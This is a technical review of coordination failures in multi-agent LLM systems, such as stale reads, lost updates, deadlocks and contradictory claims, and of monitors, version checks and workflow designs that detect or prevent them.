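With gpt-5-mini agents on all 48 tasks, the same software had a deadlock or livelock rate of 8.8%, and 81.5% of runs met every objective. Stricter control, with a mediator handling all locks and messages for the agents, cut the rate to 4.5%, but only 44.7% of runs met every objective because the mediator couldn't adapt when a tool failed.

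Another approach is to rule out deadlocks in advance. In *Provable Coordination for LLM Agents via Message Sequence Charts* (Bollig, Függer and Nowak, 2026), developers write one workflow for the whole group. Software then derives a separate program for each agent and adds messages so that an agent can tell the others which branch it has chosen. The researchers used the proof checker Lean to prove that these programs can't deadlock. The guarantee covers the exchange of messages but not the quality of what the LLMs write.

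### Agents that generate text between reading and writing

An LLM agent can take seconds or minutes to write its answer, and other agents can change what it has read during that time. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (Khan, 2026) divides each operation into read, generate and write phases. In one example, an agent reads that a trip starts on 14 June. While it drafts a flight booking, another agent changes the date to 21 June. The first agent then books the flight for the 14th.

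Khan calls this *stale generation* and defines three other anomalies:

- *Phantom tool:* an agent plans to use a tool, but someone removes it before the agent acts.
- *Causal cascade:* an agent's result stands even though it relies on work that another agent has since withdrawn.
- *Tool-effect reordering:* an agent's tool calls take effect in a different order from the one it intended.

Tool calls can take effect out of order in LangGraph, a popular framework for building agents, because it runs all the calls from one turn in parallel. Khan gave gpt-4o-mini five tools for setting up a database, the last of which opened it to live traffic. The tools and their delays were simulated. The effects came out of order in 22 of 30 turns, and traffic could reach a database that did not exist yet. The conversation log still listed the calls in the intended order, so it would not have revealed the problem.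 Claude Haiku 4.5 made one call at a time and never triggered the fault.

Khan wrote a detector for each anomaly and used Verus, a program-verification tool, to prove that each detector raises an alert exactly when the records meet the anomaly's formal definition. The definition for causal cascades is deliberately loose and includes some harmless reads.

The proofs don't show whether a stale value made any difference. To find out, Khan gave agents the current value instead and compared their decisions. The reviewer's decision changed in all 43 cases, the engineer's in 18 of 33, and the editor's in none of 100. The editor was writing a definition that didn't depend on what it had read.

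The rate of stale generation depended mostly on how Khan set up the workloads. Each had 100 sessions with gpt-4o, which is now well out of date.

| Workload | Arrangement | Sessions with stale generation |
|---|---|---|
| Plan and execute | One agent works after the other | 1% |
| Triage | Three agents in a pipeline, with some overlapping reads | 35% |
| Edit and review | Both agents read the document before either writes | 100% |

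Khan designed the first workload to suppress the anomaly and the last one to guarantee it, so neither rate measures how common it is in practice. The 35% rate also comes from a single invented pipeline.

Two further tests come closer to ordinary use. In six scenarios modelled on public templates, stale generation occurred in 90 of 600 sessions, all in the one scenario where agents shared an editable workspace. Khan then ran the detector on 600 records from MAST, a public collection of multi-agent runs, and found no cases, but few of those runs had agents reading and changing shared data in the way the anomaly requires.

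### What prevention costs

Khan tried two forms of protection against stale generation. Locking eliminated it in all three workloads. The other method checked, just before an agent wrote, whether anything the agent had read had changed. This eliminated the anomaly except in 3% of the triage sessions, where an agent read a ticket and passed on its decision without writing to the shared store, so the check never ran. Agents that only read therefore need checking too if others act on their conclusions.

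Locking raised the cost of the triage sessions by 62% with gpt-4o and by 124% with Claude Sonnet 4.5, but made no clear difference in the other workloads. The check increased the number of tokens (the units of text that providers charge for) by about 8% in one workload. When Khan increased the number of conflicts in a test with gpt-4o-mini, each rejected attempt required roughly one extra generation, so token use rises by about half if half of all attempts fail.

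The low overhead in the edit-and-review workload needs some caution, because both forms of protection discarded the reviewer's contribution in every session. Preventing a conflict adds little overhead if nobody redoes the lost work, but the document then goes without its review.

### Stale reads and lost updates

The flight booking is wrong for the traveller, but it is serializable because the result is the same as if the agent had booked the flight for 14 June and someone had changed the date afterwards. The only arrow runs from the booking to the change of date, so a search for cycles finds none.

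One more read could complete a cycle. Suppose the agent that changed the date had first checked that no flight was booked. That agent would then have to come before the booking, but the booking would still have to come before the change of date, so no order would fit.

If agents add to a shared record one at a time, every addition survives, whatever the order. A lost update therefore means that their actions fit no order. Khan tested for lost updates in Letta, a system that lets several agents share a block of memory. In each of six rounds, four gpt-4o agents each tried to add one step to a shared plan. Of the 24 additions, 18 disappeared without an error message.

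Khan also reproduced a bug in deer-flow, an agent application from ByteDance. The application displayed a to-do list while running, but the list vanished at the end. A later step had sent an empty value for the list along with its other updates, and LangGraph overwrote the existing entries with it. The entries survived under a rule that merged updates instead.

Khan classifies the deer-flow bug as a lost update, but it may not involve a cycle. If the later step never read the list, the result fits an order in which that step ran last and cleared the list. Elle would then report no error, even though the user's list is gone. Catching this bug requires a rule about what the step may overwrite.

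### Checking what an agent read

Heng's Study V shows how easily a stale read can pass ordinary checks. It used the telecom tasks of τ²-bench, a test in which an assistant controls a phone company's systems and a simulated user controls the phone. The agents ran on gpt-6-sol. Heng changed a fact after the assistant read it but before it acted on that fact.

| Protection | Writes based on the old fact | Average score from the benchmark |
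|---|---|---|
| None | 10 of 10 | 0.70 |
| Check that the current state permits the write | 10 of 10 | 1.00 |
| Also check that everything the agent read is unchanged | 0 of 10 | 1.00 |

The ordinary check failed because every write was permitted when the agent made it. The benchmark's own grader also missed the problem and gave those runs full marks. In other tasks, where Heng's change made the write itself invalid, the ordinary check worked as well as the stricter one. Heng planted all these changes, so the study doesn't show how often such changes happen naturally.

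The stricter test, a *read-set check*, also prevents dependency cycles if agents read only committed data and check and write in one uninterruptible step. Every arrow then points from an earlier commit to a later one. If U commits first and overwrites something T has read, T fails its check. Such arrows can't form a cycle, so the result is the same as if the agents had taken turns in the order they committed.

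In the timeout example, suppose A commits first. B fails its check because the program has changed, while C can still commit because the tests haven't. B then restarts, reads 10 from the program and writes it into the tests. The result matches the row for the order A, C, B.

This safety means rejecting some harmless work. If only A and B are running and A commits first, B has to start again, even though the order B, A would have been fine. A search for cycles would allow both updates, but it would also allow the flight on the wrong date. Heng points out that two agents need no check if neither writes anything that the other reads or writes. In the timeout example, no pair meets this condition.

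A read-set check can't protect a change after the agent has committed it. In another part of Study V, Heng silently undid changes the assistant had already made. Without protection, the assistant treated the job as done and scored 0 in all 15 runs. Ordinary checks raised the average only to 0.07. Heng's system also monitored completed changes and sent the assistant one notice when they were undone. The assistant then redid the change in all 15 runs and got full marks.

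## What the methods need before they can monitor LLM agents

In most of the eight cases, someone has already labelled the edges. Clocks output numbers, databases log reads and writes, and vocabulary matchers publish lists of links. LLM agents mostly produce text, so a monitor has to work out which agents dealt with one another and what each committed to before it can run a loop check.

| Case | What sits on an edge | What must hold around a loop | Cost of the check | Tolerates noise? | Names the culprit? | Tested on LLM agents? |
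|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabularies | "Same class" link | A name never returns as a different name | One pass over the links | No | No, only the chain | Yes, on 60 curation tasks |
| Clocks and deadlines | Measured offset or time limit | Offsets sum to about zero; limits never sum to less than zero | Least squares; repeated passes for limits | Yes, with a threshold | No | No |
| Cameras | Relative rotation | Rotations compose to almost no turn | Repeated passes over triangles | Yes, even gross errors | Often, if loops overlap and bad edges are unrelated | No |
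| Medical evidence | Difference with a standard error | Differences sum to about zero | One fit and a statistical test | Yes | No, and every trial may be right | Only on simulated agents |
| AI judges | Verdict that A beats B | No directed cycle | Counting wins, if every pair has a verdict | Partly, by repeating verdicts | No | Yes, on LLM judges |
| Forecasts | Shared probabilities | One joint distribution fits them all | Linear program that grows with treewidth | Partly, by measuring the distance from coherence | No | Yes, but on rules that no edge contains |
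| Sheaf monitors | Restriction maps | Some state satisfies every map | Linear algebra | Partly, by measuring each difference | The disagreeing pair, but not a wrong map | Partly, without a natural loop fault |
| Transactions | "Must come before" | No directed cycle | One pass, once the arrows are known | No | No, only the transactions in the cycle | Yes, mostly on stale reads |

The examples in the last column are weaker evidence than they seem. Researchers found the judges' circular verdicts in test sets, not in running workflows. The incoherent forecasts broke a rule about totals, and many stale reads form no cycle. Heng's split-view experiment comes closest to a working monitor because LLM agents made the mistakes and a check of the whole network found them.

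### Typed records, estimates and free text

How soon a method can monitor LLM agents depends mainly on the form of the agents' records. Methods that use typed records are ready now. A *typed record* has fields with fixed meanings, such as a customer ID, a unit, a version number, or a list of what an agent read and wrote. The values are exact, so one loop that fails the check proves that something is wrong. Ordinary software can write these records whenever an agent calls a tool, so the model doesn't have to report them.

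Such records should include versions even when the values look right. In Heng's Study III, a simulated pipeline, a source was reissued with the same value but a new revision number, while three documents still cited the old revision. Checks on the values let all eight test cases through, but a check that looked up the revisions again before the final step stopped them all.

Numerical estimates come second. The thresholds for clocks and medical trials would carry over, but they require the typical size of each error and assume that the errors are independent. When an agent estimates that a market is worth $4 billion, the standard error is seldom known. Running the agent several times shows how much its answers vary, but not the size of any bias they share. Errors may also not be independent, because agents built on the same model tend to make the same choices. In an experiment in Anthropic's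 *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), 18 of 30 agents that started at the same time gave a new branch of their code the same name, "mvp-game-loop". Estimates that share a mistake can agree around every loop, so checking the loops would not reveal it.

When calculations depend on one another in a cycle, a simple way to make them agree is to repeat them until the numbers settle. Heng tested this on a standard design problem for a supersonic jet, where the structure, aerodynamics and propulsion programs each need results from the others. Stopping after one or three passes left the programs in disagreement in all 86 cases. Repeating the passes until they agreed always worked, but took about nine times as much computation as a single pass. LLM agents may not settle this way, because their answers can change from one run to the next.

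The methods are least ready for free-text claims, because a program must first turn sentences into edges. This step can fail badly, as the sheaf monitor's results on the 990 lemmas show. *ArbGraph* (2026), a method for resolving conflicts between documents, relies on the observation that factual contradictions usually occur in particular attributes, such as dates, places and quantities. A monitor could extract only those attributes, which would be easier than extracting every claim.

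*Quantifying Cross-Query Contradictions in Multi-Query LLM Reasoning* (2026) proposes a more general check for a single model that answers many questions about one case. The model restates each answer as a logical formula, and a solver tests whether all the formulas so far can be true together. If they can't, the solver returns a conflicting subset to guide the repair. This finds contradictions with or without a loop, but it still depends on the model translating its answers into formulas correctly.

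### What agent traces record

A *trace* is the record of a run. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that standardises such records for software in general, is drafting a format for AI agents. The format divides a trace into *spans*, each of which describes one timed step, such as a call to an agent or a tool. According to OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, the span for an agent call can hold the agent's name, identifier and version, the conversation, the data source, the model and the number of tokens. It includes the messages only if developers opt in to record them. The format has no dedicated fields for units or for the versions of the records an agent read, so developers have to add this information or recover it from the messages.

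The format is also unfinished. Wang (2026), writing for the software vendor TrueFoundry, reports in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* that the project moved the format to a separate repository in June 2026 and had made no official release by 21 August.

Spans don't always end up in one place. *Autonomous Multi-modal Agents for ITOps Observability* (2026) describes a system for IT operations in which five agents each write their own log. Following a request requires joining the logs of every agent it reached. This would be much easier if the agents passed a common trace identifier with their messages.

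Even a complete trace may not show what supports a claim. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes what influenced a decision from what supports it. For example, a false entry in an agent's memory can cause an action without being evidence for anything. A dependency check needs a record of influences, because it tracks what each agent read before it wrote. A loop check on claims needs a record of what each agent asserted and which other claim the assertion was about. None of the 26 benchmarks and datasets catalogued in the survey evaluates the whole chain from source to decision.

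Some of this information is hard to recover afterwards. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) argues that an agent's reasons cannot in general be reconstructed from its saved state. *Property-Level Reconstructability of Agent Decisions* (2026) adds that tracing standards define what software should capture, but not whether that is enough to reconstruct a decision. Having agents fill in a typed record when they make a claim is therefore safer than inferring the claim later.

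*S-Bus* (Khan, 2026) tried to recover read sets without changing the agents, by logging their web requests to a shared store. Within a single step, the log captured only 26.1% of the items that agents referred to. When Khan counted everything an agent had fetched since its session began, the log covered 99.8% of the items that agents said they had used. But agents overstated what they had used, by 32% according to an LLM judge and 49% according to a human. Khan therefore puts the coverage of reads that mattered below 70%.

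### Recovering the agent graph from messages

Some frameworks record what agents said but not who depended on whom. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Know the Shape, Find the Fault*, describe MAScope, which reconstructs the pattern of communication in four steps:

1. Cut the trace down to about 4,000 tokens and replace the agents' names with placeholders.
2. Have an LLM list up to 24 relations, such as one agent using another's output or reading from a shared pool of messages. Each relation must cite a passage in the trace.
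3. Check every relation against its passage with fixed rules, and let the LLM retry rejected ones once if too many fail.
4. Classify the whole network as a pipeline, a hub, a group of peers or a shared message pool.

MAScope identified the correct shape for 93.8% of 851 public traces, but these came from three frameworks that each used only one shape, so it could have done this by recognising the framework's style. On 408 traces from a single framework that ran all four shapes, accuracy fell to 76.5%, compared with 25% for guessing. For shared message pools, accuracy was 56.9%.

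A loop check needs the individual edges, so even a perfect score would not be enough. For example, the label "hub" doesn't show whether two workers also relied on each other's notes. Ten agents that all deal with one another have 45 edges, almost twice the 24 relations MAScope allows.

Liu and colleagues built MAScope to classify failures, and the graph's shape alone helps with this task. When a small model received the recovered shape, its macro-F1, the average F1 score over 14 kinds of failure, rose from 0.173 to 0.346. This is close to the 0.372 that a larger model scored without the shape. For 1,000 runs of one workflow, recovering the shape once and reusing it with the small model would cost about 6% as much as having the larger model diagnose every run. A loop monitor can't reuse the graph so freely, since an edge may exist in one run and not in the next.

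### From a trace to a repair

Suppose a planner agent orders a report on a country's 2025 wheat crop. Three research agents look up the harvest, exports and prices, and a writer agent merges their results into a table with one row per season. Harvest figures use calendar years, but export and price figures use marketing years, which run from one summer to the next.

The monitor first builds the agent graph. The planner has an edge to each researcher, and each researcher has an edge to the writer. The graph has six edges and five nodes, so its cycle rank is 2.

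Next, it extracts from the messages how each pair of agents matched their names for the same crop. To make the claims comparable, it labels each marketing year by its first year, so 2025/26 becomes 2025.

| Edge | Claim in the trace | Change in the year |
|---|---|---|
| Planner–harvest | Crop 2025 is harvest 2025 | 0 |
| Planner–exports | Crop 2025 is marketing year 2025/26 | 0 |
| Planner–prices | Crop 2025 is marketing year 2025/26 | 0 |
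| Harvest–writer | Harvest 2025 is season 2025 | 0 |
| Exports–writer | Marketing year 2025/26 is season 2026 | +1 |
| Prices–writer | Marketing year 2025/26 is season 2025 | 0 |

Each claim passes an edge check. Naming a season after the year it ends is a reasonable convention, and converting 2025/26 to season 2026 and back gives 2025/26.

The spanning-forest check starts from crop 2025 and follows the planner's three edges and the edge from harvest to writer. Following these edges gives "season 2025" as the writer's name for the crop. Of the two remaining edges, the one from prices to writer also gives season 2025 and passes, but the one from exports to writer gives season 2026 and fails.

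The monitor then shows a witness cycle, with the passage behind each step. The cycle equates crop 2025 with marketing year 2025/26, then with season 2026, harvest 2026 and finally crop 2026. This mistake leads the writer to combine figures from different years in the report. If the harvest was 40 million tonnes in 2025, and exports were 18 million tonnes in 2024/25 and 10 million in 2025/26, the writer's row for season 2025 has a harvest of 40 million and exports of 18 million. The export share is then 45% instead of 25%.

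The loop through exports and prices also fails, while the loop through harvest and prices passes, so the fault is probably on one of the two edges at the exports agent. More loop checks can't show which one is at fault, because every loop that contains one edge contains the other. The methods for cameras need a denser graph than this one.

Someone has to settle the matter with other evidence. If the planner meant the wheat sold in the marketing year that ended in 2025, its agreement with the exports agent was wrong. Otherwise, the writer should rename the export seasons. The monitor should hold back the report and send the case to one arbiter, because Heng's agents removed too many links when all of them received the same complaint. The planner is suited to that role here because it knows what the brief meant. After the correction, the monitor repeats the failed test and the writer recalculates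 the row.

The same trace can be used for a dependency check if it includes versions. Suppose the harvest agent reads the export notes and then revises its own, while the exports agent reads the old harvest notes and revises the export notes. Each agent must then come before the other, which is a directed cycle. The names in the table would not reveal the cycle because they don't show which agent read which notes.

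### How misread links become false alarms

Extraction is the bottleneck, because one misread link is enough to break a sound loop. Suppose the program misreads each link with probability p, independently of the others. A sound loop of k links then raises a false alarm with probability

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

With p = 2%, this is 1 − 0.98³ = 5.9% for three links and 1 − 0.98⁵ = 9.6% for five. The true figures are slightly lower because two misreadings occasionally cancel. The wheat workflow has six links, all on loops, so about 11% of sound runs would raise at least one alarm.

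| Links misread | Three-link loop | Five-link loop | Run with ten links on loops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.0% | 4.9% | 9.6% |
| 2% | 5.9% | 9.6% | 18.3% |
| 8% | 22.1% | 34.1% | 56.6% |

Real contradictions may be much rarer than this. If 10 of 1,000 separate three-link loops contain one, the other 990 produce about 58 false alarms at a 2% error rate per link. Even if the monitor finds all ten, about 15% of its alerts are real.

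Re-reading the links of each flagged loop adds only about 200 readings to the original 3,000 in this example. If the second reading's mistakes are independent of the first's, a sound three-link loop fails both times with probability 0.059², or 0.35%. About three false alarms would then remain, and three quarters of the alerts would be real.

The second reading won't be independent of the first if the text is ambiguous. If half the misreadings recur every time, about 3.1% of sound loops still fail twice. That leaves 30 false alarms for ten real contradictions. Using a different model for the second reading may help, and so may asking the agent what it meant.

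Re-reading also hides some real contradictions. With "same or opposite" labels, misreading one link makes a broken loop appear to close. The monitor misses about 6% of broken three-link loops if it reads each loop once, and about 11% if it reports a loop only when it fails to close on both of two readings. This is less of a problem for years or units, where a random misreading rarely cancels the real contradiction.

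A program can also miss links. In a simpler test in *S-Bus* with one agent at a time, Khan had gpt-4o infer from an agent's text which shared records the agent had used. gpt-4o found 59% of those records, and 92% of the records it named were correct. A program that found each link between agents independently at the same 59% rate would find all three links in only 0.59³ ≈ 21% of three-link loops. The model is old and the task was different, so these figures are only a rough guide. Still, a monitor that reports no contradictions should also report how many loops it could test.

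### Conflicts that disappear before anyone compares them

The contradictions a monitor can find also depend on whose records it reads. In *Multi-Agent Memory Inconsistency*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) planted 73 numerical conflicts in the documents for 11 legal review tasks. For example, a company's revenue might have one value in some folders and another elsewhere. Agents had to read the documents and write a report on anything suspicious.

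The researchers compared three arrangements: a single agent did everything, a lead agent could delegate to workers, or the lead had to delegate. In the third arrangement, each worker read its own share of the documents and the lead could not read any. GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5 each did every task twice under each arrangement, with similar spending.

| Share of planted conflicts | Single agent | Delegation optional | Delegation required |
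|---|---|---|---|
| Agents read both claims between them | 50.2% | 62.8% | 68.7% |
| Both claims reach the lead | 50.2% | 54.8% | 24.4% |
| Final report contains both claims | 18.3% | 25.8% | 15.8% |
| Final report flags the conflict | 16.2% | 24.2% | 13.2% |

When delegation was required, the agents found more of the evidence, but most of it didn't reach the lead. Workers passed on both claims for only 35.2% of the pairs they had read between them. A figure that conflicts with another worker's documents looks unremarkable to a worker who has read only their own, so they have no particular reason to mention it.

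Leads also missed some conflicts when they had received both claims. They flagged 72.2% of the conflicts when one worker had supplied both claims, but 17.1% when the claims came from different workers. A worker that supplied both claims may already have pointed out the conflict.

Detection fell slightly with required delegation, from 71 of 438 conflicts (16.2%) to 58 (13.2%). Both GPT models did worse, but Haiku did slightly better. Required delegation combined several restrictions, so the fall can't be attributed to delegation alone. The loss between workers and lead is much larger and occurred with all three models.

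Each of these conflicts consists of two values for one quantity, so comparing the values would expose it without a loop check. A contradiction around a loop stays detectable only if at least three claims survive the same handoffs, so summaries probably lose even more of these contradictions. A monitor should therefore read the workers' own traces, which in this study contained both claims almost three times as often as the material that reached the lead.

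### Removing the cycle instead

Developers can often avoid loop checks by changing the workflow, for example by giving all the evidence to a single agent. Anthropic had groups of four agents choose between two options, with the decisive facts split among the agents. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly almost every time, while groups of Mythos 5 agents did so about 85% of the time and groups of other models 17–36% of the time.

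But an agent can read two conflicting claims during a long review with a general brief and still not compare them. The single agents in the study by Zhang and colleagues read both claims for half the conflicts and flagged only 16%. Heng's single agent left no conflicts, but it had a short list of candidate links and explicit rules for checking them. A single agent also gives up parallel work, and it covered fewer of the documents.

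One compromise is to let the lead read documents as well as delegate, which gave the highest detection rate for all three models. Another, from Yao, Song and colleagues (2025) in *Can Dependencies Induced by LLM-Agent Workflows Be Trusted?*, is to run subtasks one after another, so that each builds on all the answers verified so far. Their system accepts a short stretch of text only if several different models support it. They report accuracy gains of up to 30% over existing systems, and a higher effective speed than parallel pipelines because agents don't keep correcting the same misunderstanding.

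Another option is a hub that owns the shared fields. In the wheat workflow, the planner could keep a table that equates crop 2025 with harvest 2025, marketing year 2025/26 and season 2025, and every agent would have to use it. An edge check between the writer and the hub would then find the mistake, as long as the agents make no side agreements about the same fields. An orchestrator that receives only summaries can't serve as this hub, because the summaries may leave out the conflicting claims.

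The hub can become a bottleneck, and a wrong entry in it spreads to everyone without creating a contradiction around any cycle. Someone also has to decide which fields it should hold. Heng simulated 200 purchasing projects with about 12 possible fields each, and a search procedure found that 3.5 fields were enough on average. When the rules changed during each project, the original fields were no longer enough in 185 of the 200, and software that kept using them either approved invalid purchases or blocked valid ones.

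The third option is a shared store that checks the version numbers in an agent's read set before each write. This prevents dependency cycles if the store records every read, but not contradictory claims. The agents in the wheat workflow could take turns, read only current versions and still disagree about the seasons.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management*, tested such a store, called STORM, on 16 programming projects. They compared it with a single agent and with agents that worked in separate copies of the files and merged the copies at the end. The table gives the average share of tests passed per project and then the share of all tests passed, which gives more weight to large projects.

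| Model | Single agent | Separate copies | STORM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 66.4% / 20.7% | 63.8% / 24.6% | 82.5% / 46.2% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 75.3% / 34.0% | 57.4% / 16.7% | 70.5% / 61.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 65.2% / 26.8% | 44.0% / 18.5% | 63.2% / 32.3% |

STORM beat separate copies in every comparison, and it passed the most tests overall with every model. But with Qwen and DeepSeek, a single agent did better on the average project. Coordination was also expensive. With Sonnet, STORM cost $292, compared with about $66 for the single agent, based on its reported cost per point. Version checks also can't detect when two agents have made incompatible assumptions in different files, so STORM has agents explain their intentions in comments.

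Keeping every contribution can make a document more likely to contradict itself. When Khan had several agents write to the same record, the resulting text contradicted itself in every trial with version checks and in 85.6% of trials without them. Without the checks, later writes erased some of the conflicting text. Khan recommends version checks only where each agent writes to its own record and reads from shared ones.

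Rejecting a write wastes the agent's work, especially when the agent has read many records and the change that caused the rejection doesn't affect its plan. *CoAgent* (2026) lets the agent decide whether a change matters and redo only the steps that relied on the old value. This saves tokens, but safety depends on the agent's judgement. Locking records before agents read them avoids wasted generation, and Khan recommends it when wasting an LLM call is worse than missing a contribution.

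| Arrangement | Loop checks are unnecessary when | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| One agent sees everything | The evidence fits into one context and the agent compares it | Less parallel work and narrower coverage |
| Hub owns the shared fields | Agents take those fields only from the hub | Bottleneck, upkeep, and errors that reach everyone |
| Store with version checks | The concern is the order of reads and writes | Repeated work, and no protection against conflicting claims |

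For the wheat report, a shared table of names would take less work than a monitor. Loop checks are more useful when no agent is allowed to hold all the shared fields, for example because the agents belong to different companies, or when agents agree on new translations during the run. In these cases, a monitor that works from typed records can safely block a step, but one that works from free text should only flag the step for review until its developers have measured how often it misreads a link.
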